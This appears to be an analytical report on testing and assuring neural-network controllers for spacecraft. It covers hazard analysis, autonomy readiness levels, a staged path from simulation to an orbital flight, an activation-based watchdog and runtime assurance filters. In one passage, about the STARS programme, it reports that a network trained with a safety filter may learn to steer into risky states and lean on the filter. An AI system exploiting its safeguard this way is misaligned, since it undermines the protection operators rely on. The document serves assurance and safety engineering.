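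The table of constraints contains another slip. For the hazard of too many false negatives, or missed risks, Crombie and Byrne propose a requirement on the true negative rate, which is the share of harmless items that the model correctly ignores. Raising that rate reduces false positives but does not reduce missed risks. A separate constraint on the true positive rate does cover missed risks, but a developer who used the wrong row could tune the model in the wrong direction.

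### What STPA leaves to testing

A team can use STPA to find that it needs a limit on false positives, but not to set that limit or check whether the model meets it. Suppose managers write 2,000 paragraphs a week, 20 of which describe real risks, and the model catches 18 of those. If it also flags 5 percent of the 1,980 harmless paragraphs, it produces 99 false alarms, and only about 15 percent of its flags are correct. If it flags 1 percent of them, nearly half of its flags are correct. Reviewers might tolerate a model with the lower false positive rate and ignore one with the higher rate, yet an STPA diagram would look the same for both. To tell them apart, engineers have to run each model on labelled reports and count its mistakes.

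Crombie and Byrne's second case was closer to a space mission, but the system existed only as a concept. It would use a neural network to find faint objects in infrared images for space domain awareness, the military's term for knowing what is in orbit and what it is doing. Separate monitors, which would also need training or tuning, would check the network's inputs and outputs.

Many of the mitigations for the office tool were organisational, such as peer reviews, staffing and access controls. For the infrared detector, Crombie and Byrne treated the design as early-stage and concentrated on technical faults in its architecture. The detector processes each image without using earlier ones and delivers the result very quickly, which presumably leaves a person little time to catch a mistake. Crombie and Byrne found that developers would need tools to help them study the monitors' statistics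 along with the images. That is useful to know before anyone builds the system, but it doesn't show how many faint objects the detector would miss.

STPA belongs mainly in a programme's concept development and requirements writing, when the architecture is still easy to change. Crombie and Byrne would carry its results into later threads, for example by turning a hazard into a requirement for monitoring in service. They number the threads from 0 to 3. Thread 0, which identifies risks to the attributes of trust, is new since the 2021 report. At the time of the briefing they had not finished the infrared study, and they planned to offer help with real systems next. They also wrote that engineers would need more worked examples from space.

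### Readiness levels for autonomy

A programme manager also has to judge how mature a technology is before paying to develop it further or putting it on a satellite. The usual measure is the technology readiness level, a NASA scale from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the system has worked on real missions.

In 2019 the Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, created a group to work on trusted autonomy in space. The Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness (STAR) levels came out of that group, not Aerospace. Kerianne Hobbs, then at the Air Force Research Laboratory, was the lead author. One of the ten authors, Benjamen Bycroft, was from Aerospace. Bycroft and JPL's Martin Feather had also co-written both papers on the JPL trial.

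Hobbs and colleagues give three reasons why the ordinary scale is inadequate for autonomy. Engineers can track a component's size, weight and power as it matures, but the value of autonomy lies in its decisions, which must be right in a wide and poorly defined range of circumstances. Autonomy also moves authority from people to software, while the ordinary scale assumes a trustworthy human operator. Finally, nobody can fully reproduce space on the ground, and a mistake in orbit can be very expensive. This last reason also applies to a new thruster, so the case for a separate scale rests mostly on the first two.

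Hobbs and colleagues propose two nine-level scales, one for the readiness of the autonomy and one for people's trust in it. Each readiness level has four parts: assurance (evidence that the autonomy works), context (the maturity of its role and setting), implementation (the state of the code), and operations (how it works with its operators). They illustrate both scales with a hypothetical mission in which a learned controller docks one satellite with another.

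| Level | Readiness, in the docking example | Trust, in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company proposes learned docking software and considers its risks | The designer finds the expected performance acceptable |
| 2 | Researchers train a prototype on a very simple model of a spacecraft | The designer also understands the performance |
| 3 | The prototype handles rotation too, and developers compare runtime assurance designs | A tester finds the performance acceptable and understandable |
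| 4 | The software runs in a detailed simulation that includes contact forces, and operators watch | A tester does so in varied conditions, including ones that could cause errors |
| 5 | The software runs on a flight-like processor and steers vehicles that imitate spacecraft on the ground | An operator finds the performance acceptable and understandable in simulation |
| 6 | The software runs in real time on the actual spacecraft hardware, with normal and abnormal inputs | An operator does so in a relevant environment |
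| 7 | A satellite in orbit practises docking with a simulated target | An operator does so in the operational environment |
| 8 | Two real satellites approach and dock in stages, and operators approve each stage | An operator does so in varied conditions, including ones known to cause errors |
| 9 | The software has succeeded on several programmes and operators keep monitoring it | The whole community of operators accepts and understands it |

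A system can be at different levels on the trust and readiness scales. If trust is high and readiness is low, operators may rely on software that is not good enough. In the opposite case, they may refuse to use software that works.

The trust scale measures whether people accept a system, which they may do even when it doesn't deserve acceptance. Hobbs and colleagues draw this distinction themselves, but the scale addresses it only partly, by requiring people to see the system in conditions where it may fail. It doesn't specify how many operators or trials are needed, or how many errors are permitted. The readiness scale is similarly vague. At level 4, testers should run a "relatively small but sufficient" number of scenarios, and each programme must decide what is sufficient.

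The readiness scale also appears to contain a copying error. Level 6 requires flight-standard code, but the level 7 entry for code repeats the level 3 entry word for word and requires only early prototypes. A reviewer who applied the scale literally would accept less mature code at level 7 than at level 6, just before the software's first flight.

The paper is more practical about gathering evidence in orbit. AEGIS, a program that selects rocks for Mars rovers to study, first planned its observations without carrying them out. NASA uploaded it to the Opportunity rover in December 2009, almost six years into the mission, when the team could accept more risk. It has been in routine use on the Curiosity rover since May 2016, and the Perseverance rover has used it as part of its main mission.

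For spacecraft that fly close together, Hobbs and colleagues suggest an intermediate step in which two real satellites stay 50 kilometres apart while their software behaves as though they were 1 kilometre apart. Unlike in shadow mode, the software's commands move a real spacecraft and affect what it does next, with little danger of a collision. But a camera 50 kilometres away can't supply a close-up view, so engineers would presumably have to simulate some of the sensor data.

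Programme managers would use the STAR levels when making funding decisions and in reviews before each move towards flight. The levels do not describe how much authority the software has, which *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) treats as a separate question. A mature system might still only suggest manoeuvres to a human.

It is unclear whether any programme has adopted the STAR levels. Hobbs and colleagues called them a starting point, said they were not meant to replace the ordinary technology readiness levels, and asked readers to report how they had used them. Hobbs has since moved to Aerospace. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) uses the ordinary levels to describe the progress of a learned attitude controller.

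### The framework's standing by 2026

Aerospace has kept promoting the Trusted AI Framework, usually as something still to come. In September 2025, the company wrote in *Aerospace Drives AI Integration to Advance U.S. Leadership in Space* that the framework "will provide guidance, resources and training" across the space sector. Aerospace had first issued the framework in April 2020, so it may have meant a new edition or a wider roll-out, but the article does not specify.

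Two months later, the company's policy centre published *Artificial Intelligence and the Space Enterprise*, an issue brief in which Frakes, Melbourne and colleagues (2025) wrote that future research must work out how to test, verify and build trust in systems that use AI. They did not mention the Trusted AI Framework, even though Lauren Perry co-wrote both the framework and the brief. The omission is not very surprising, because the brief is mainly meant to explain terms and applications to policymakers. Still, if Aerospace's experts had considered the framework a finished answer, the brief would have been an obvious place to recommend it.

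The brief also helps explain why experience with such methods is growing slowly. Of the areas Frakes and colleagues examined, AI is most widespread in the analysis of satellite images and other satellite data, where an analyst can often check a result before anybody acts on it. Large satellite constellations increasingly avoid collisions on their own, but they use conventional algorithms, partly because they lack training data. Nobody knows which of the many thousands of close approaches would have ended in a collision.

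In 2026 The Aerospace Corporation formally made the framework part of its AI strategy. *Harnessing the Power of AI*, a summary of the strategy, lists a trusted AI framework for space applications as one of five intended outcomes. The others are AI solutions for space programmes, aids for operations and decisions, better modelling and simulation, and curated datasets. Mission assurance is one of the strategy's six lines of effort, and its main task is to implement the framework.

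According to the summary, this will involve "guaranteeing performance and reliability", but a framework without pass marks cannot guarantee either. The Aerospace Corporation says it is using the framework to verify, validate and test mission-critical AI, but it does not name any system that has been through the process or publish any results.

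## Testing a learned controller from simulation to orbit, 2026

In October 2026, Hobbs and colleagues published results from a neural network that had steered a satellite in orbit. Eighteen of the paper's 22 authors work at Aerospace. The paper sets out a sequence of ground tests and two in-flight protections, without citing the Trusted AI Framework. It follows one learned controller from its first simulations to orbit.

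The work starts from a "trust gap", an idea from the 2022 paper on autonomy readiness levels by Hobbs and colleagues. Engineers don't trust autonomous systems that have had little testing, so they give them few chances to be tested further. A satellite's owner will not readily let a controller that has never flown operate it, so the controller never builds up a flight record. The proposed solution is to make the ground tests more realistic in steps, so that each step gives the owner a reason to pay for the next.

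### Why recorded data are not enough

Traditional spacecraft verification and validation concentrates on whether the code runs correctly on the flight computer. Engineers often feed the software data recorded from an earlier simulation and check its output, but the recording stays the same whatever the software commands. If a network always turned the spacecraft two degrees too far, a replay would show a series of slightly wrong commands. In flight, each overshoot would change the network's next input, and the spacecraft might settle harmlessly or swing back and forth until it lost its target. Engineers can tell these outcomes apart only with a closed-loop test, in which the system's decisions affect its later inputs.

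A simulator can close the loop, but it leaves out some details of the real system. Training takes thousands to millions of simulated runs, so the simulation has to be simple enough to run quickly. A controller that works in simulation may fail on a real spacecraft because of sensor noise, weak actuators or missing physics. Engineers call this the simulation-to-reality gap.

A German team took a learned controller from simulation to orbit before the American flight. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that controlled InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite from the universities of Würzburg and Berlin. The satellite turns by spinning small motorised reaction wheels in the opposite direction. Shortly before launch, the team learned that the wheels might be inaccurate below 350 revolutions per minute, so it redesigned the network to avoid those speeds with the help of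 magnetic actuators. The team also varied the satellite's simulated moments of inertia by up to 15 percent during training so that the network would not depend on exact values. In orbit, the part of the network that drove the wheels worked well enough alone.

### The ground tests in order

| Stage | Real parts | Simulated parts | Failures it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-fidelity simulation | Only the controller's software | The spacecraft and its surroundings, from textbook equations | Poor basic behaviour, rare bad combinations of conditions, badly chosen success criteria |
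| High-fidelity simulation | Only the controller's software | The same in more detail, with models checked against spacecraft data | Unexpected effects between subsystems, actuators that reach their limits |
| Processor-in-the-loop | The flight processor | The spacecraft, its sensors and its actuators | Bad timing, wrong message formats, software too slow for the processor |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The processor, plus flight components such as the attitude control board and reaction wheels | The spacecraft's motion and surroundings | Faulty connections, components that respond differently from their models |
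| Robotic emulation | A moving mock-up, often with real sensors | The orbit, usually scaled down | Sensitivity to noise, camera failures, trouble when two craft touch |

Low-fidelity simulations take so little computing that engineers can run thousands of them. They can pick starting conditions at random or use adaptive stress testing, in which a program searches for conditions that make the controller fail.

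In Aerospace's hardware-in-the-loop set-up, the processor commands a real control board, which drives real wheels. The wheels don't turn a spacecraft, so a separate computer uses information from the board to calculate how the spacecraft would have moved and sends the new state back to the processor. Hobbs and colleagues have not yet measured the force the actuators produce or injected faults such as a broken sensor. Their hardware tests therefore show how the network performs with working equipment, but not how it responds to failures such as a stuck wheel, which a mission assurance reviewer would also want to know.

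Robotic emulation adds physical motion. An air bearing lets a mock-up rotate with very little friction, while robotic arms and drones can carry mock satellites along a simulated path. If one metre in the laboratory represents 1,000 metres in space, an error of one centimetre becomes an error of ten metres. This makes it a demanding test of a controller's tolerance for noise, though it may be harsher than the real mission. Water tanks and smooth granite floors are better for studying contact between two spacecraft. People can also take part in the tests, so designers can find out whether operators understand the system and can take back control.

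Hobbs and colleagues write that each stage has defined criteria for moving to the next, but don't publish any. For low-fidelity simulation, they ask only that the algorithm pass basic checks before anyone spends money on better models. A programme would have to write the remaining criteria itself. Before hardware tests, for example, it could require that the flight processor issue every command on time and that the spacecraft meet its pointing limits in closed loop.

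### A watchdog that reads the network

Ground tests can't cover everything a spacecraft may encounter, so Hobbs and colleagues add two protections that run in flight. The first is a watchdog called BetterNet, which monitors the network and warns when its performance is likely to degrade. Aerospace America reports that BetterNet was used earlier on images from ExoRomper, a machine vision experiment aboard the small satellite Slingshot-1.

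BetterNet uses activations, the numbers a network calculates between its input and output. On the ground, engineers run the controller through many simulations, recording the activations and a chosen measure of performance. They then fit a statistical model that relates the two. In flight, the model uses the current activations to estimate how well the controller is about to perform. It also gives an outlier score, which rises when the activations are unlike those in the simulations and the estimate is therefore less reliable.

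The watchdog could catch problems earlier than a check on the spacecraft's position or speed. But like the controller, it learns from simulation. If the simulator leaves out an effect that doesn't show in the activations, the controller can make an error that the watchdog misses.

### How runtime assurance changes a command

The second protection is runtime assurance, which checks the controller's command against set limits, regardless of how the controller works. A switching design replaces an unsafe controller with a backup, which may be a simple recovery manoeuvre or another controller that can finish the mission. A filtering design keeps the original controller running and changes its command only as much as needed to meet the limits.

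The filter that Hobbs and colleagues describe uses control barrier functions. Engineers write each limit as a quantity h that is positive when the spacecraft is safe and zero at the limit. The filter then enforces

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where α(h) is zero at the limit and grows with h. Far from the limit, h may fall quickly. At the limit, it may not fall at all. Among the commands that obey this rule, the filter picks the one closest to what the controller wanted. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) applies the method to a spacecraft rotating about three axes, and one axis is enough to show how it works.

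Suppose a spacecraft may turn at no more than 1°/s. It is turning at 0.9°/s when its network commands an acceleration of 0.2°/s². Let ω be the turning rate and u the acceleration, and choose h = 1 − ω² and α(h) = h. Since h changes at a rate of −2ωu, the rule becomes

−2ωu + 1 − ω² ≥ 0

−1.8u + 0.19 ≥ 0

u ≤ 0.19 / 1.8 ≈ 0.106°/s²

The filter therefore passes on 0.106 instead of 0.2. Below about 0.82°/s it would have left the command unchanged, and at 1°/s it would allow no further acceleration in that direction.

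The guarantee assumes that the filter updates continuously. If the filter held the acceleration at 0.106°/s² for one second, the spacecraft would reach about 1.006°/s, exceeding the limit. With ten updates a second, the spacecraft would stay below the limit. InnoCube's control loop runs once a second, so a filter on that spacecraft would need a larger margin or a version of the rule designed for slow updates.

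Limits can also conflict, for example when an antenna must face a ground station but a sensor on the same satellite must avoid the Sun. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) lets the filter relax low-priority limits, at a heavy mathematical penalty, when no command satisfies every limit. At least one limit must stay rigid, and a person has to set the order of priority.

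### From STARS to a flight network

The controller that flew grew out of Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS), a three-year programme that Hobbs led at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). For a hypothetical mission, the team trained networks to inspect or dock with another satellite, built filters to keep the networks within limits, and designed a screen on which an operator could adjust those limits (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025, *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*). They tested the parts in simulation, on drones that imitated satellites, and on processors suitable for space. The networks and most of the filters ran in well under two milliseconds, fast enough for ten updates a second.

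The STARS team found that a network trained with a filter may learn to rely on it, steering into risky states until the filter intervenes. The team could discourage this by subtracting from the network's score at each intervention. A programme that trains with a filter should therefore also test the network without it.

The flight had a narrower task than inspection or docking. The satellite was a 6U CubeSat, a small standard satellite about the size of a shoebox, in a circular low orbit. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a set direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun, with as little effort as possible. It produced waypoints, which are target orientations, and the satellite's attitude control system carried them out. InnoCube's network set the torque of each wheel directly, so the German flight was a harder test of how well a network controls real actuators.

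This also limits which protections engineers can use. A filter like the one in the worked example needs access to low-level commands. Hobbs and colleagues explain that with waypoints, engineers can adjust the target before it reaches the controller or switch to a backup, but cannot directly enforce limits on torque or speed.

The team trained the network by reinforcement learning in a textbook-level simulation. Hobbs and colleagues don't give its size, though they describe such networks as usually having two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 nodes each. They refer readers to a separate paper by Santos and colleagues for details of the controller. After training, the tests went as follows:

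1. **Low-fidelity simulation.** The team ran thousands of tests, including searches for difficult combinations of conditions.
2. **More detailed simulation.** It then put a model of the actual satellite into Basilisk, an open-source spacecraft simulator. Hobbs and colleagues call this medium fidelity.
3. **Processor-in-the-loop.** Ten tests on the spacecraft processor exposed two problems. The network was sending commands so often that the satellite had no time to settle between manoeuvres, and there was an error in the calculation of the waypoints. The team fixed both.
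4. **Hardware-in-the-loop.** Eight tests added a twin of the satellite's attitude control board. Hobbs and colleagues name no specific fault that these tests found.

The team skipped robotic emulation, mainly because the network's task did not include sensing or perception. The whole method is likewise limited to how a system decides and acts, and does not cover how it interprets camera images or works with other spacecraft.

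The commanding problem is good evidence for closed-loop tests. Each command could have looked reasonable in a replay, and engineers would have seen that the commands came too fast only if a spacecraft responded to them. If a controller passed eight independent, randomly chosen tests, an engineer could be 95 percent confident only that it fails less than about 31 percent of the time. With 3,000 passes in simulation, that limit would fall to about 0.1 percent, but it would apply only to the simulated world. Hardware tests help find integration mistakes, but reliability estimates still have to come mostly from simulation.

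### What happened in orbit

The satellite held its sensor near the set direction while the Sun was far enough away. As the Sun approached, the network turned the sensor aside and kept it outside the 45-degree zone. At about 1,250 seconds, this put the sensor more than 30 degrees off target, which violated the pointing requirement but still met the safety one. This was the right behavior, because no controller can satisfy both requirements once the Sun is within 15 degrees of the set direction.

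The ground tests matched the flight well. Their attitude error was usually below 5 degrees, and the largest differences came while the satellite settled after big turns. Hobbs and colleagues made this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions, which nobody could have known precisely beforehand. They accept that preflight tests can give trends and likely bounds but not exact predictions. Their conclusion that ground tests can "accurately predict on-orbit behavior" therefore goes further than one scenario with known starting conditions can support.

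BetterNet's estimate of performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, almost six minutes before the satellite missed its pointing requirement. Its outlier score correctly stayed low, because the simulations had included similar situations. These results are encouraging, but the Sun's path is easy to calculate, and in a low orbit the Sun can move by about four degrees a minute relative to the satellite's frame of reference. A few lines of ordinary code could have given the same warning. A better test would use a failure that nobody could predict and would count false alarms. Bycroft, a co-author, is also named on patents for this kind of monitoring, so an independent trial would help.

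AFRL (2026) announced what appears to be the same flight on 28 July, without naming Aerospace. According to AFRL, the network controlled the satellite within a single orbit and without human intervention. The watchdog and the runtime assurance ran only in shadow mode, so neither could change a command. The flight therefore tested the network but provides no evidence that either protection can rescue a spacecraft. Hobbs and colleagues leave the runtime assurance results to a later paper.

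The German network was first tested in orbit months earlier, on 30 October 2025, according to *Orbiting satellite uses AI to reorient itself*. Djebko and colleagues protected the satellite with a simpler but active "safety cage" that compared its measurements with set limits. If something looked wrong, the safety cage turned the network off and put the satellite in a safe idle state.

### Could engineers prove that a controller is safe?

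Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that a controller will behave correctly from every starting state in a given range, whereas tests sample its behaviour. Hobbs and colleagues consider formal verification impractical for complex spacecraft control, because current methods handle only a few variables over short periods. The STARS team and researchers at Stanford had some success on a small problem, analysing a network for docking in two dimensions to prove that the spacecraft would always reach its target and never arrive too fast. Hobbs and colleagues called this a state-of-the-art achievement that also showed the limits of the approach.

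The proof is difficult because, at each step, it has to track the whole region of possible states through both the network and the physics. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, explain that tracking only a rough outline of the region loses too much precision, while more exact methods cannot handle large networks. Their algorithm starts with loose bounds and refines them by splitting the problem into smaller pieces. It improves substantially on earlier tools, but they still call scale the central obstacle.

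Two-dimensional docking is a simple problem but remains a challenging benchmark. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), one docking controller was safe in every trial across the test region, but the method could certify it only after changes to five small parts of its policy. This doesn't show that the original controller would have crashed, because a proof can fail when its bounds are too loose.

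In *A Tailored V&V Framework for Robust, Certified AI in Autonomous Asteroid Landing*, a paper from November 2026, Gallon, Caroselli and colleagues study a network that finds pixels spoiled by stray light, so that the lander can avoid choosing a site there. They ruled out formal verification, partly because the model had to be so complex, and instead certify a statistical limit on its errors. Their method, conformal prediction, adjusts a model's output using a set of labelled examples until its errors should stay below a chosen level. One of their guarantees is that, for at least 99 percent of new images, no more than 1 percent of pixels will be false positives of the kind they measure.

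The guarantee holds only if the new images come from the same kind of source as the examples. When Gallon and colleagues added blur, sensor noise and darkened edges to the images, the original network's accuracy fell from 98.8 to 73.3 percent, and they acknowledge that such a shift invalidates the certified limit. The asteroid work therefore supports Hobbs and colleagues on formal proof. It is useful for a camera system, but it doesn't show that a learned controller will keep a spacecraft safe over a sequence of decisions.

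Proving a safeguard correct may be more practical than proving the network correct. In *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, Shojaei (2026) surrounds learned components with a shield that enforces nine rules. Shojaei verifies the shield's predictor with a model checker, a program that tests logical claims exhaustively. The network then needs no proof of its own, provided that the rules cover the real dangers and the shield always has a safe command available.

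### Fitting the tests into a programme

Hobbs and colleagues present their sequence as a progression through technology readiness levels, but they don't assign a level to each stage or link the stages to programme reviews. The stages appear to roughly match the autonomy readiness levels of 2022. Low-fidelity simulation would support levels 2 and 3, detailed simulation level 4, processor tests level 5, tests on the flight hardware level 6, and a demonstration in orbit level 7. Robotic emulation would fit around levels 5 and 6, depending on how much of the real system it includes.

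A programme could then ask for simulation results at its preliminary design review, while the controller is still easy to change, and for processor results at the critical design review, before it commits to the final design. It could ask for hardware results at the review that clears the system for flight. For future missions, Hobbs and colleagues recommend many quick simulations, fewer processor tests, and hardware tests only for the riskiest scenarios or the final design. If the team retrains the network after a review, it should at least repeat the simulations and the closed-loop processor tests.

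AFRL and the InnoCube team each uploaded a network to a satellite that was already in orbit. A programme that does the same can launch before deciding whether to trust the network, since the satellite can rely on its ordinary controller until then. This works best for attitude control, where a satellite may lose power or radio contact after a mistake but usually has time to recover. A wrong thruster command near another spacecraft can cause a collision within minutes, so a programme that wants a network to fly such manoeuvres would need runtime assurance that has already worked in flight with the authority to intervene.
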